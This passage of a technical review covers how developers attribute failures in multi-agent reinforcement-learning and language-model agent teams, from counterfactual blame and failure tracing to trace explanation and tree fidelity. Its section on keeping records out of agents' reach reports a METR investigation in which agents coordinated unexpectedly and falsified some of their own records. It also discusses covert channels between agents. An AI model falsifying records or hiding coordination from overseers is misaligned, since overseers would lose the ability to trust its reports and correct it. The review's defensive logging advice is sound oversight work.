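Shapley shares are averages over many missions. Heuillet and colleagues say the shares cannot explain a single episode or action. Suppose robot 2 turns away from the rubble just as robot 3 arrives, and the mission ends on −3 points. Robot 2 may have the largest share in the team, but that doesn't show whether its turn caused the failure. To find out, a developer has to ask what would have happened in the same mission if robot 2 had stayed. If a replay with that one change scores 15, the turn lowered the score by 18 points.

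Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, define this effect as

E[*Yₐ* | *τ*] − *Y*(*τ*),

where *τ* is the recorded episode, *Y*(*τ*) is its outcome and *Yₐ* is the outcome if the agent had taken action *a* instead. They then work out how the effect spread. In one simulated case, a clinician and an AI system treat a patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overruled the AI at step 10 and given vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, instead of mechanical ventilation, the treatment would have succeeded with a probability of 82%. Of that effect, 54.4% came through the patient's condition and 45.6% through what the clinician and the AI would have done later. A clinician could not be expected to foresee the AI's later responses, so Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest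 that the clinician should receive 73.5% of the blame for the decision. The AI's responses account for the other 26.5%.

A failure often has many causes in this sense. The researchers took 600 failed treatments and looked for single changes that would have raised the expected outcome by at least 0.8 on a scale from failure (0) to success (1). They found 8,728, or about 15 per failure. Developers therefore need a further rule to decide which change matters, such as choosing the earliest one or the one easiest to build into the next version. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes earlier work that uses the Shapley value to divide blame among agents. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) treats such causal work as a foundation for research on teams of language-model agents. *Rethinking Failure Attribution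 in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise argues that one failed run by such a team can have several plausible attributions.

Counterfactual answers also depend on assumptions, because several models can fit the same records but give different answers about what would have happened otherwise. Triantafyllou and colleagues get a single answer by restricting how chance enters the model, but acknowledge that such restrictions often fail in practice. Developers have an easier task before release because they can save the simulator's random numbers and replay a mission with one action changed, which is impossible with a real fire.

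### Tracing the first agent to go wrong

A mission with four robots and 30 steps contains 120 actions, each with five alternatives, so it helps to narrow the search for the cause of a failure. The first robot to behave oddly may only be reacting to a smaller deviation by a teammate. In *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) therefore search in two stages.

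The first stage looks for unstable policies. At each step, the program takes the action *a*\* that an agent currently prefers and calculates *J*(*o*) = −log π(*a*\* | *o*), which is low when the policy strongly prefers that action given the observation *o*. It then changes the observation by a small amount *η* and measures

*L* = *J*(*o* + *η*) − [*J*(*o*) + ∇*J*(*o*) · *η*].

The part in square brackets is what *J* would be if it kept changing at its current rate. Suppose robot 3 gives waiting a probability of 90%, so *J* is 0.11. At the current rate, a slight change in its sensor readings would raise *J* to 0.12, which corresponds to a probability of 89%. If the probability actually drops to 70%, *J* is 0.36, so *L* is 0.36 − 0.12 = 0.24. A large *L* means tiny changes in what the robot senses could alter its behaviour in its current state. The program learns each agent's normal range from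 missions without faults, and flags the first agent to leave its range.

The second stage checks whether a teammate pushed the flagged agent into that state. It uses critics, which are networks that estimate each agent's expected return from the overall situation and all the agents' actions. Training often produces critics, although agents don't need them to act. When it hasn't produced suitable ones, Shefin and colleagues fit them afterwards.

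The program differentiates the flagged agent's critic with respect to each teammate's action. The first derivative measures how strongly the teammate's action affects the flagged agent's expected return. The second derivative shows whether the harm accelerates as the teammate deviates further. For each teammate, the program adds up the teammate's recent departures from its normal range, counting only the steps where the harm accelerates and giving the latest steps more weight. It then repeats the search from the teammate with the highest total. It stops when no teammate has a significant total or when the search returns to an agent it has already visited.

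In one episode with five agents, the researchers disrupted agent 3 from step 5 to step 8. The first stage flagged agent 1 at step 7, while agent 3's signal hardly rose. The second stage correctly traced the problem to agent 3. It also produced a graph with arrows showing which agents influenced which others, how strongly and how quickly.

To measure accuracy, Shefin and colleagues forced one agent to take bad actions, so they always knew which agent was the true source. They used two training methods, MADDPG and HATRPO, and two environments. The environments were Simple Spread, in which agents must spread out to cover a set of landmarks, and a three-against-three battle in StarCraft.

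| Environment | Training method | Correct after first stage | Misleading first flags corrected | Correct after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | MADDPG | 95.7% | 66.9% | 98.6% |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | HATRPO | 99.1% | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents | MADDPG | 88.1% | 40.1% | 92.8% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents | HATRPO | 98.9% | 48.6% | 99.2% |
| StarCraft | MADDPG | 84.0% | 70.8% | 88.2% |
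| StarCraft | HATRPO | 94.8% | 67.7% | 98.3% |

The final accuracy of 88.2% to 99.4% is far better than guessing among three or five agents, but most of it comes from the first stage. Tracing influence upstream added 0.3 to 4.7 percentage points. In StarCraft with MADDPG, the first stage was wrong in 16% of episodes. Correcting 70.8% of those errors would raise accuracy to about 95%, but the final accuracy was 88.2%. The 70.8% correction rate covers only episodes in which an affected agent raised the first flag, so either many errors were of another kind or the second stage overturned some correct answers.

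Another experiment tested the influence measure by disrupting an agent either when the critics indicated strong, accelerating influence on a teammate or when they did not. Disruptions at the strong moments led to longer instability in 54.5% to 82.4% of comparisons, depending on the environment and training method. On a measure based on the team's reward, they did more damage in only 47.7% to 62.3% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance. The influence measure is therefore better at predicting how long a teammate's policy stays unstable than how much the disruption harms the team.

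The method assumes that every failure starts with a single agent, and the experiments were designed so that this was true. Coordination failures break this assumption. If one robot waits north of the rubble and another waits south of it, each is doing what its training rewarded, and neither is the source of the problem. Both policies may also be stable, with each robot almost certain to wait. The program could then flag neither robot, or flag one more or less arbitrarily.

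### Disagreement as a warning

*Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) describes a way to look for possible coordination failures before a mission starts. Agents that share a reward should have similar estimates of the return from the same situation. If one agent's estimate is 100 and another's is 20, at least one is probably wrong, and the starting state is worth testing.

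Let *Mᵢ*(*s*) be the highest return that agent *i* expects from any of its actions in state *s*. The total disagreement is

*D*(*s*) = Σ |*Mᵢ*(*s*) − *Mⱼ*(*s*)|,

where the sum covers every pair of agents. If three of the rescue robots expect 15 points and the fourth expects −3, three pairs differ by 18 and *D* is 54. A state has a Q-value gap if *D* exceeds a threshold, which Gross and colleagues set so that about one starting state in ten qualifies. Their method, DisQ, runs a test mission only from states with a gap. To check a state, each agent's network has to run just once, with no simulation.

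They applied DisQ to two ways of generating starting states. One picks them at random. The other is a genetic search, which repeatedly combines and alters the starting states that produced the lowest rewards. There were four environments:

- Simple Spread, with two to six agents.
- Speaker Listener, in which one agent knows the destination and has to signal it to another agent that can move.
- Coin Collector, in which two agents gather coins on a grid.
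- Knight Wizard Zombies, in which a knight fights zombies and a wizard heals.

The agents either shared one network or each learned their own. The paper calls these centralised and decentralised training. A mission counted as a failure if its reward was among the lowest 5% for that team under random testing. The failure rate for random starts is therefore about 5%, or slightly higher where many missions tie. The table gives the share of executed missions that failed.

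| Environment (agents) | Networks | Random | Random with DisQ | Genetic | Genetic with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Collector (2) | Shared | 8.6% | 13.2% | 15.3% | 25.0% |
| Coin Collector (2) | Separate | 5.6% | 5.2% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| Knight Wizard Zombies (2) | Shared | 5.2% | 4.6% | 5.7% | 5.2% |
| Knight Wizard Zombies (2) | Separate | 5.9% | 5.9% | 6.4% | 5.5% |
| Speaker Listener (2) | Shared | 5.0% | 10.9% | 8.0% | 18.2% |
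| Speaker Listener (2) | Separate | 5.0% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
| Simple Spread (2) | Shared | 5.0% | 5.5% | 8.7% | 7.6% |
| Simple Spread (2) | Separate | 5.0% | 8.5% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
| Simple Spread (3) | Shared | 5.0% | 3.4% | 20.7% | 5.9% |
| Simple Spread (3) | Separate | 5.0% | 8.4% | 13.0% | 11.7% |
| Simple Spread (4) | Shared | 5.0% | 7.0% | 27.2% | 26.4% |
| Simple Spread (4) | Separate | 5.0% | 7.6% | 10.8% | 15.0% |
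| Simple Spread (5) | Shared | 5.0% | 6.8% | 19.2% | 22.0% |
| Simple Spread (5) | Separate | 5.0% | 6.6% | 16.3% | 14.3% |
| Simple Spread (6) | Shared | 5.0% | 5.5% | 5.2% | 5.5% |
| Simple Spread (6) | Separate | 5.0% | 6.9% | 5.0% | 6.7% |

With random starts, DisQ significantly raised the failure rate in 10 of the 16 settings and lowered it in one. Adding it to the genetic search raised the rate in only half of the settings. Its main benefit is reducing the number of missions needed. In Speaker Listener with separate networks, the genetic search with DisQ found 1,008 failures in 4,444 missions, whereas random testing needed 25,000 missions to find 1,250. But the genetic search alone found 2,691 in 25,000, so a developer with a fast simulator may find more failures by running every mission.

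DisQ made no useful difference in Knight Wizard Zombies, where the agents' starting positions explain only 0.4% of the variation in reward, compared with 7.0% in Simple Spread with two agents. Most failures in Knight Wizard Zombies showed no gap at any point. DisQ also depends on well-trained networks. When two agents in Simple Spread shared a half-trained network, the states DisQ selected led to failure less often (2.7%) than random states did (5.0%).

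In other cases the gap appears too late. In Simple Spread with two separate networks, 22.3% of failures had a gap at the start, 59.5% developed one only during the mission and 18.2% never had one. The method also can't be used with many teams, because it needs a separate estimate of expected return from each agent. Q-learning provides this, but several popular training methods do not.

The more basic limitation is that agents can agree and still be wrong. Gross and colleagues examined one failure in which two agents both expected a reward of about −40, but the mission ended on −83. The agents disagreed by only 4.5 points, just over the threshold of 3.79, so their shared error was roughly ten times as large as their disagreement. The robots on opposite sides of the rubble could be a clearer example. Each comes from a training run in which waiting there led to success, so both may expect 15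 points. *D* would then be close to zero, even though this is the kind of failure named in the paper's title.

Gross and colleagues found that agents collided more often in failed missions. In Simple Spread with two separate networks, collisions occurred in 47.6% of failures and 21.7% of other missions. The researchers do not claim to have isolated coordination failures, since a low reward can also result from one agent playing badly.

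### What to run first

For the rescue team, a developer should begin by stopping one robot at a time and comparing the scores with those of the full team. This needs only a simulator and works with any kind of policy. Running 1,000 missions with the full team and 1,000 with each robot stopped takes 5,000 missions in total. These missions also cover the broken teammate in the sample requirement. If stopping robot 4 changes nothing, robot 4 was probably contributing nothing. If the developer also wants Shapley shares, she has little reason to approximate them, because exact shares would take 16,000 missions for a team this small.

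If the robots have separate Q-learning networks, she can rank possible starting states by their gap and test those with the largest gaps first. She should test a random sample too, because even in a favourable case more than three-quarters of failures had no gap at the start. She also needs to test missions with robots from different training runs, whatever their gaps. When a mission fails, the method of Shefin and colleagues can suggest which robot to examine, and she can test the suggestion by replaying the mission with that robot's action changed.

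An operator with ten seconds to decide can't use a Shapley share or a graph of influences. A live alarm based on the Q-value gap might suit them better, but most of its alarms would be false. In Simple Spread with two separate networks, a gap appeared at some point in 81.8% of failed missions and 37.6% of the others. Since failures were rare, only about 12% of the missions that set off an alarm would have failed.

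The developer can use the stopped-robot tests to give her more useful advice, such as "If robot 4 stops at the rubble, no other robot will replace it, so send robot 1." The developer should first check in the simulator that sending robot 1 works.

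## Explaining agents built on language models from their records

Most methods for finding the cause of a failure need numbers such as rewards, action probabilities or estimates of expected return. Developers who build agents on a commercial language model often have only a trace that people can read.

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model reads the task, writes reasoning and calls a tool, such as a web search or a database. Software adds the tool's result to the text that the model reads next, and the loop continues until the model gives a final answer. Agents in a team also send each other messages and often have different instructions and tools.

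Suppose a fire service uses three such agents to prepare a briefing before its robots enter a building. The commander asks which stairwell is wide enough for a stretcher and whether the gas is off. The planner agent divides up the work. The researcher agent finds a floor plan that shows the east stairwell is 1.4 metres wide, then queries the gas supplier's system and receives an error message. The writer agent produces the briefing: "Use the east stairwell. The gas is off."

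A developer who reads this trace can see that nothing in it supports the second sentence. Real traces are much harder to read because they can run to hundreds of pages. They also mix facts about what happened with the agents' own statements about why.

### What a record can establish

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, sort the links in such records by how they came to exist:

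- The software that runs the agents recorded an instrumented link automatically. An example is that the researcher opened the floor plan.
- A person or a model added an inferred link afterwards, such as the judgement that the floor plan supports the advice about the stairwell.
- An agent reported a declared link itself. The writer might state that it chose the east stairwell because of the floor plan.

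Declared links are the weakest evidence because written reasoning is text the model produced, not an observation of the computation behind its answer. A model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on a stored note it never mentions.

The survey also separates what influenced an action from what justifies it. If the writer had a note from last week's mission that read "gas off", the note might explain why the briefing contained that sentence, but it would give the commander no reason to believe the sentence. A developer can test whether the note had any influence by deleting it and running the agents again. She needs several runs with the note and several without, because a language model can give different answers to the same text.

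### When stated reasons and actions come apart

Poker is convenient for testing an agent's stated reasons because software can calculate the odds behind every decision. In *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six language models played Texas Hold'em against each other and against five simple programs with fixed styles of play. Before each action, a model wrote its reasons and its intended move in a set format. It also scored every opponent on five traits, including aggressiveness and risk tolerance, and updated the scores after each hand.

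Two auditors, a set of fixed rules and a language model, then compared the stated reasons with the action and with facts such as the chance of winning. An explanation counted as "rationalised" if it contradicted the action or the facts, was implausible, or left out a belief that mattered. The table covers all 2,427 decisions.

| Stage of the hand | Decisions | Rationalised, according to the rules | Rationalised, according to the language model |
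|---|---|---|---|
| Before any shared cards | 1,533 | 15% | 31% |
| Three shared cards | 411 | 27% | 61% |
| Four shared cards | 291 | 33% | 64% |
| Five shared cards | 192 | 39% | 65% |

Stated reasons fitted the facts less well once the game became more complicated. The language-model auditor also found rationalised explanations for 77% of high-risk actions and 38% of other actions. But the two auditors often disagreed, and both tested whether a stated reason was consistent with the facts, not whether it caused the action. A model can give a reason that fits the cards perfectly but had no effect on its choice, or accurately report a bad reason that did.

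The experiment with opponent scores gives better evidence about causes. The researchers raised or lowered one score, for instance to make an opponent look more aggressive, and left the rest of the text unchanged. They repeated each condition 50 times per model to separate the effect from random variation. The action changed in about a quarter of cases, and the shift was in the expected direction 88% to 89% of the time, so the recorded beliefs did affect play.

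The developer of the briefing team could run a similar test by changing the width on the floor plan from 1.4 metres to 0.7 and running the writer again. If the writer still recommends the east stairwell "because it is wide enough", the width on the plan probably did not determine its advice.

### Turning a trace into an explanation

Asking a language model to summarise a trace is easy, but the summary may repeat an agent's unsupported claims or add new ones. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, therefore check the material before a model turns it into prose. Their method has five steps:

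1. Convert the raw log into a standard sequence of actions and results, keeping what the agent wrote separate from what its tools returned.
2. Split the user's request into requirements that someone could check separately. The commander's request has two, the stairwell and the gas.
3. At each step, have a language model propose which requirements the agent now treats as settled and what evidence the trace contains for each. Every proposal must point to a specific entry in the trace.
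4. Use ordinary code to discard proposals that point to a missing entry or the wrong kind of entry, and to label how well the agent's behaviour matches the evidence.
5. Have a language model write the explanation from the resulting report, without adding anything to it.

The method is to infer what an agent treats as settled from what it does next. If the researcher passes its findings to the writer after the error message and never mentions the gas again, it is treating the question about the gas as settled, whatever reasons it gives. The table applies four of the method's eight labels to the briefing team.

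| What the agent does | Does it treat the question as settled? | Did a tool return evidence? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the east stairwell after opening the floor plan | Yes | Yes | Externally grounded |
| Reports that the gas is off after an error message | Yes | No | Ungrounded |
| Searches for the stairwell's width again after opening the plan | No | Yes | Missed external evidence |
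| Queries the gas supplier again after the error | No | No | Genuine gap |

The other four labels cover cases in which the agent's own text contains evidence. If the researcher had written "the gas is presumably off by now", the method could label the briefing's claim "self grounded", which counts as consistent with the evidence. This is a weakness, because the claim's only support is the agent's own statement. For a safety question, a developer should treat that label as a warning.

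Vineis and colleagues applied the method to 548 traces of agents answering questions, many of which required web searches or calculations. For 32 of the traces, a person built a reference report directly from the log. The researchers measured the share of the entries in this reference that each automatic report reproduced. An entry counted only if every detail was right, including the evidence it cited.

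The method averaged 0.816 on this scale. When the same language model filled in the same report format from a single prompt, it averaged 0.061, and 74% of its reports scored zero. The strict scoring exaggerates the difference, because one wrong detail makes a whole entry count as wrong. Still, the low score shows that the report format was not enough without the intermediate steps and checks.

Results also varied with what the traces contained. The method scored 0.90 and 0.84 on two agents whose traces recorded their tool calls, but 0.64 on a third whose traces mostly contained the agent's own reasoning. The third agent had only eight traces, so the difference may have other causes.

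Human raters found none of the method's 32 written explanations unfaithful to the trace, compared with 46% of the explanations a model wrote directly from the raw log. They were satisfied overall with 97% of the method's explanations and 31% of those written directly from the log. For 18% of the 548 traces, the model working directly from the log produced no explanation after 20 attempts. Some of those logs were too long for it to read at once.

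The researchers also tried to replace the human raters with a language model. The model rated 83% of a set of directly written explanations satisfactory, whereas people rated only 22% of them satisfactory. It was much better at judging faithfulness when it could compare each explanation with the method's structured report, and identified 14 of the 16 explanations that people had judged unfaithful. Developers who grade explanations automatically should therefore give the grader a specific reference to check them against.

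The study covered only question answering, and its raters did not have to use the explanations for anything. The method also explains how an answer came about but does not show whether it is right. If the floor plan dates from before a renovation, the advice to use the east stairwell may be wrong even though it is externally grounded.

### Explaining features or whole runs

Before language-model agents became common, researchers usually explained a prediction by scoring its inputs, often with Shapley values. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) ask whether this approach still works when an agent takes many steps.

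They first applied feature-based methods to two programs that sort job advertisements into computing jobs and others. They changed the inputs slightly and checked whether the most influential words stayed in the same order. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the order does not change, was 0.86 for a simple statistical model and 0.61 for a neural network. These results do not show how stable the explanations would be for agents.

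The study's agent experiments used traces of 50 airline customer-service tasks and 33 web-research tasks. A language model read each trace without being given the task's outcome and marked whether six kinds of problem occurred, including choosing the wrong tool and losing track of the current state. An agent loses track of the state if, for example, it cancels a flight and later acts as if the booking still existed.

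In the airline tasks, the model found this problem in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Agents succeeded in 37.5% of runs with the problem and 73.5% of runs without it. This difference is a useful clue for developers, but only 16 runs had the problem. It also doesn't show that losing track caused the failures, since harder tasks may make agents more likely both to lose track and to fail. The percentages imply 31 successes and 19 failures, but the paper elsewhere reports 28 and 22.

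Some marked problems were harmless. The model marked incorrect tool use more often in successful airline runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%), perhaps because agents recovered from minor errors. The web tasks had only two successes, too few for a comparison.

Chaduvula and colleagues then combined the two approaches. They trained a simple model to predict success in the airline tasks from the six marks, and used Shapley values to rank the marks by their influence on the prediction. Departing from the user's intent had the most influence, followed by losing track of the state. This ranking might help a developer decide which common problem to fix first, but she still has to read the trace or the marks for a particular run to find out what went wrong for one passenger.

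The researchers conclude that feature-based methods cannot reliably diagnose failures in an agent's run. Their experiments support this only for scores that summarise whole runs. They did not use these methods to explain an individual step, for example by identifying which words in the log led the writer to state that the gas was off. Scoring the inputs might still help with that.

### Naming the agent and the step

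When a team of agents fails, developers want to know which agent caused the failure and at which step. Researchers often test automatic methods for finding these on Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs in which experts agreed on the responsible agent and step. Of these runs, 58 come from a team that people designed and 126 from teams that a program assembled.

The right answer depends on the definition of a decisive step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses the benchmark's definition, the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead uses the earliest step after which no continuation could succeed.

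Suppose the researcher opens an outdated floor plan at step 4, and the writer sends the briefing at step 12 without checking the plan's date. Under the first definition, the answer is step 4, because a current plan would have prevented the error. Under the second, it is step 12, because until then any of the agents could still have noticed the error. A developer might improve the search in the first case and add a check before the briefing goes out in the second.

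The next table gives recent accuracies on Who&When. The figures for random guessing, simple prompting and the specialised method come from Liao and colleagues. Those for the three newer models come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), where each model received the trace one step at a time.

| Method | Designed team: agent | Designed team: step | Assembled teams: agent | Assembled teams: step |
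|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Simple prompt with the whole trace | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| Specialised method, using GPT-4o | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.9% | 35.7% | 65.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.6% | 39.3% | 61.9% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.1% | 35.7% | 66.7% | 50.8% |

Zheng and colleagues tested five recent commercial models, which identified the right agent in 57% to 82% of runs and the right step in 25% to 52%. Finding the step is harder because an agent may act many times in one run. It was especially hard in the designed team's traces, which were longer.

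The specialised method starts from the wrong final answer and traces its information back to the earlier steps that supplied it. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat the same attempt without progress. From these it selects up to four suspect steps, and a language model judges whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed. Without the search for loops, the method's accuracy at finding the step that caused the failure in assembled teams fell from 50% to 33%.

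Newer models with a simple prompt did about as well as this method did with the older GPT-4o. The comparison is rough because Zheng and colleagues' percentages cover only 63 runs by assembled teams and 28 by the designed team. With 28 runs, one run changes the result by almost four percentage points. A newer model might improve this method too, but three other models that Liao and colleagues tried with it, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did worse than GPT-4o did.

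Other methods do not ask a model for a written answer. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) reports finding the step more accurately than methods based on language models, and in 79% less time than the fastest of them. Zheng and colleagues trained simple probes on the activations of small language models while the models read the traces. With one of these models, Qwen 7B, the probe found the right step in 48% of runs by assembled teams, compared with 14% for the best prompt.

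Zheng and colleagues conclude that such models contain information about the failure that does not appear in their answers. But the probes learned from labelled examples, while the prompted models received none, so the probes may partly have learned where in a trace the experts tend to place the error. StepFinder uses a step's position to adjust its scores, so position probably carries some information.

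All these accuracies measure agreement with experts. Nobody corrected the chosen steps and reran the agents, so some "wrong" answers may be real causes the experts did not choose. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* points out that the usual format, which names one agent and one step, can be extended to chains of several causes.

A developer can test whether the named step caused the failure. She restores the run to that point and lets the agents continue, perhaps ten times with the step corrected and ten times without. If the agents succeed in eight of the corrected runs and one of the others, the step probably mattered. The rescue robots can be tested with the same kind of replay, but this one requires a more complete record. She needs each agent's instructions and memory, every message and tool result, and the exact version of the model. According to Zheng and colleagues, *Seeing the Whole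 Elephant* shows that complete traces can also substantially improve automatic attribution.

### Keeping records out of the agents' reach

All of these methods assume that the record is genuine, but agents can falsify it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 agents coordinated in ways that their developer, OpenAI, had not intended. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research and found that agents had falsified some of the records.

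An explanation based on a false record can pass every check in Vineis and colleagues' method, because its pointers lead to entries that exist but whose contents are false. So developers need to keep the record where the agents cannot change it. The program that writes the log should run outside the agents' environment, under an account they cannot use. It should also record each command at the point where the tool receives it. If the gas supplier's system logs every query, a developer can check whether the researcher sent one.

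Such a log can still miss communication through channels nobody thought to record. The rescue robots could signal by where they stood, and language-model agents may be able to leave text in any storage they share. Developers should list everything that more than one agent can write to, then log or block each item.

Making later changes to the log detectable also helps. A common technique is to add to each entry a short code calculated from that entry and the previous code. If someone alters entry 12, its code no longer matches, and neither does any code after it. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate all the codes, so the developer should regularly store the latest one somewhere else. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes tamper-evident agent records that use a blockchain for this purpose. In their survey of traces, Wang and colleagues found no mention of such protection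 in the descriptions of the recording systems they reviewed.

These codes reveal changes to an entry but cannot show that it was true when the agent wrote it. Even when nobody has altered the log, developers should give more weight to what the tools recorded than to the agents' stated reasons.

### What end users expect

End users seldom read traces. They decide what to delegate based on what they expect an agent can do, and advertising shapes those expectations. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, examined the marketing of 102 products sold as AI agents. They found three main promises: to operate other software for the user, to create things such as slides and websites, and to find and analyse information.

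The researchers then watched 31 people test these promises with two commercial agents, Operator and Manus. Most participants often used chatbots, but none had experience with agents. Each attempted two of three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. They had 20 minutes per task and described their thoughts as they worked.

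The tasks were deliberately simple. Participants generally completed them and were impressed by the agents, but they ran into five kinds of difficulty:

- The agents' abilities did not match what people expected.
- The agents acted as if people already trusted them, without having given them grounds to.
- They did not adapt to the different ways in which people wanted to work with them.
- They produced an overwhelming amount of communication.
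- They were poor at judging their own abilities and progress, which made it hard to work with them.

Manus already showed its users a detailed log of its actions, so access to a record does not solve these problems by itself. More text may make them worse for people who have to act on the result. The study was too small to show how common each problem is, and it did not test whether better explanations would help. Public documentation of what an agent can do might correct some expectations before anyone uses the agent.

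The three agents' log is of little use to the commander. A briefing like this would be more useful: "East stairwell: 1.4 metres wide, according to the floor plan. Gas: not confirmed, because the supplier's system returned an error." She could read it in a few seconds and know that someone must call the gas supplier before the robots go in.

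## Checking that an explanation is true of the agents

Developers should check an explanation against the agents before anyone relies on it. Otherwise, if operators later predict the robots badly, the developers won't know whether the operators misunderstood the explanation or the explanation was wrong.

### Agreement and lost reward

The basic measure is fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches what the policy does. Developers can calculate it for any explanation that predicts actions, such as a decision tree copied from a network. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, use the share of cases in which the two agree:

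*F* = (1/|*D*|) Σ **1**[*π̂*(*x*) = *π*(*x*)].

Here *D* is a set of observations not used to build the tree, *π* is the network and *π̂* is the tree. The term in bold is 1 when both choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Farooq and Iqbal built trees to copy the policies of five simulated drones that exchange messages as they capture three targets. The trees matched the networks' actions on 97.9% of 20,000 observations. Trees that received only raw observations, without derived facts such as the distance to the nearest target, matched them 78.2% of the time.

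*D* should contain the situations the agents actually reach. If the network stays in control, *D* should come from the network's own missions. If the tree will take over, *D* also needs missions with the tree in control, for the same reason that VIPER trains on them. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) builds its trees from both kinds of run.

Fidelity counts every step equally, though some mistakes reduce the reward far more than others. Developers should therefore also let the trees control all the agents at once and measure the loss in reward, *J*(*π*) − *J*(*π̂*). For a balancing task, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) separately reports how often the tree maintains balance for 1,000 steps and how closely its commands match the original's.

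The measures can conflict, as they did for ReShap's moon-landing policies. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), a *Road Runner* tree chose the same move as its network only 54.7% of the time but scored higher. Despite its higher score, the tree is a poor explanation of the network, since anyone who used it to predict the network's next move would be wrong almost half the time.

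### Five agents at once

Trees that each match their own agent closely can still often fail to match the team as a whole. Suppose each of five trees matches its network on 95% of steps, and errors are independent across trees and steps. All five then match on 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of steps, and throughout only 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8% of ten-step stretches. To match throughout 95% of such stretches, each tree would need a fidelity of about 99.9%. Farooq and Iqbal give no joint fidelity for their drones. If errors were independent, a fidelity of 97.9% for each drone would mean that all the trees match on 90% of steps and throughout 35% of ten-step stretches.

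Real errors are unlikely to be independent. All five trees match on 75% of steps if they never err on the same step, and on 95% if they always err together. In the second case, they match throughout about 60% of ten-step stretches if errors are independent from one step to the next, and throughout more of them if errors come in long runs.

Correlation therefore often improves the joint figure, but the errors may be concentrated where the agents depend on each other. If robots spend a tenth of their time at the rubble and every mismatch happens there, a tree with 95% fidelity overall is right only half the time there. In Farooq and Iqbal's tests, 68% of mismatches occurred when a drone had at least three others within communication range. They do not say how often the drones were that crowded, so the error rate in crowds is unknown.

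Their results also show why high fidelity is no guarantee. They prove that the probability of a bad event under the network is at most the probability under the tree plus *H* × *ε*, where *H* is the number of steps and *ε* is the share of mismatches. With 200 steps and 2.1% mismatches, the added term is 4.2, which makes the limit useless because a probability can't exceed 1. They therefore ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes. The estimated chance of a collision was 0.3% for the trees and 0.2% for the networks, but the estimated chance of capturing all three targets was 43.8% for the trees and 48.2% for the networks. Developers should likewise run the networks and record at each step whether every tree matches its network, so that they don't have to assume anything about how the errors are related.

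### Changing what the explanation calls important

An explanation can predict actions well and still give the wrong reason for them. Suppose the explanation is that robot 3 waits because no teammate is in range. If teammates are usually out of range when the smoke is thick, the rule "wait in thick smoke" could fit the records equally well. To distinguish the two with an intervention test, the developer writes down what each explanation predicts, then places a teammate beside robot 3 in thick smoke.

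*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires that the explanation in such tests predict the effects of the changes to within a stated tolerance, and that the changes be of a kind that occurred in the model's training. If a developer makes a teammate vanish in mid-corridor, robot 3 may behave strangely simply because that never happened in training.

Researchers used to skip this step. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about game-playing agents that rested on saliency maps. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence. Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses by changing the game itself instead of blurring pixels:

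- In *Breakout*, players bounce a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The maps highlighted a gap in the wall, which suggested that the agent aimed for gaps. But when the researchers moved the gap sideways, the highlighting did not reliably follow it.
- In the maze game *Amidar*, the maps highlighted the displayed score. False scores made the agent play worse, by amounts that depended on how the researchers altered the score, yet the maps hardly changed.
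- Enemies in *Amidar* seemed to stand out more on the maps when they were near the player. Moving them closer or further away made almost no difference.

These tests covered only two games and one training method, so they show that such claims can fail but not how often. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which then need to be tested by experiment. They recommend that each claim state what the map highlights, what the agent has learned about the highlighted feature and what behaviour should result. For robot 3, the claim might be that the map highlights the teammate sensor because the robot has learned to recognise a partner, so the robot will start work whenever a partner comes into range.

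Even an accurate map can mislead. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a Pong agent whose maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested that it was trying to get the ball past its opponent. When the researchers hid the opponent, the agent could no longer return the ball. It had apparently learned to use the opponent's position to locate the ball.

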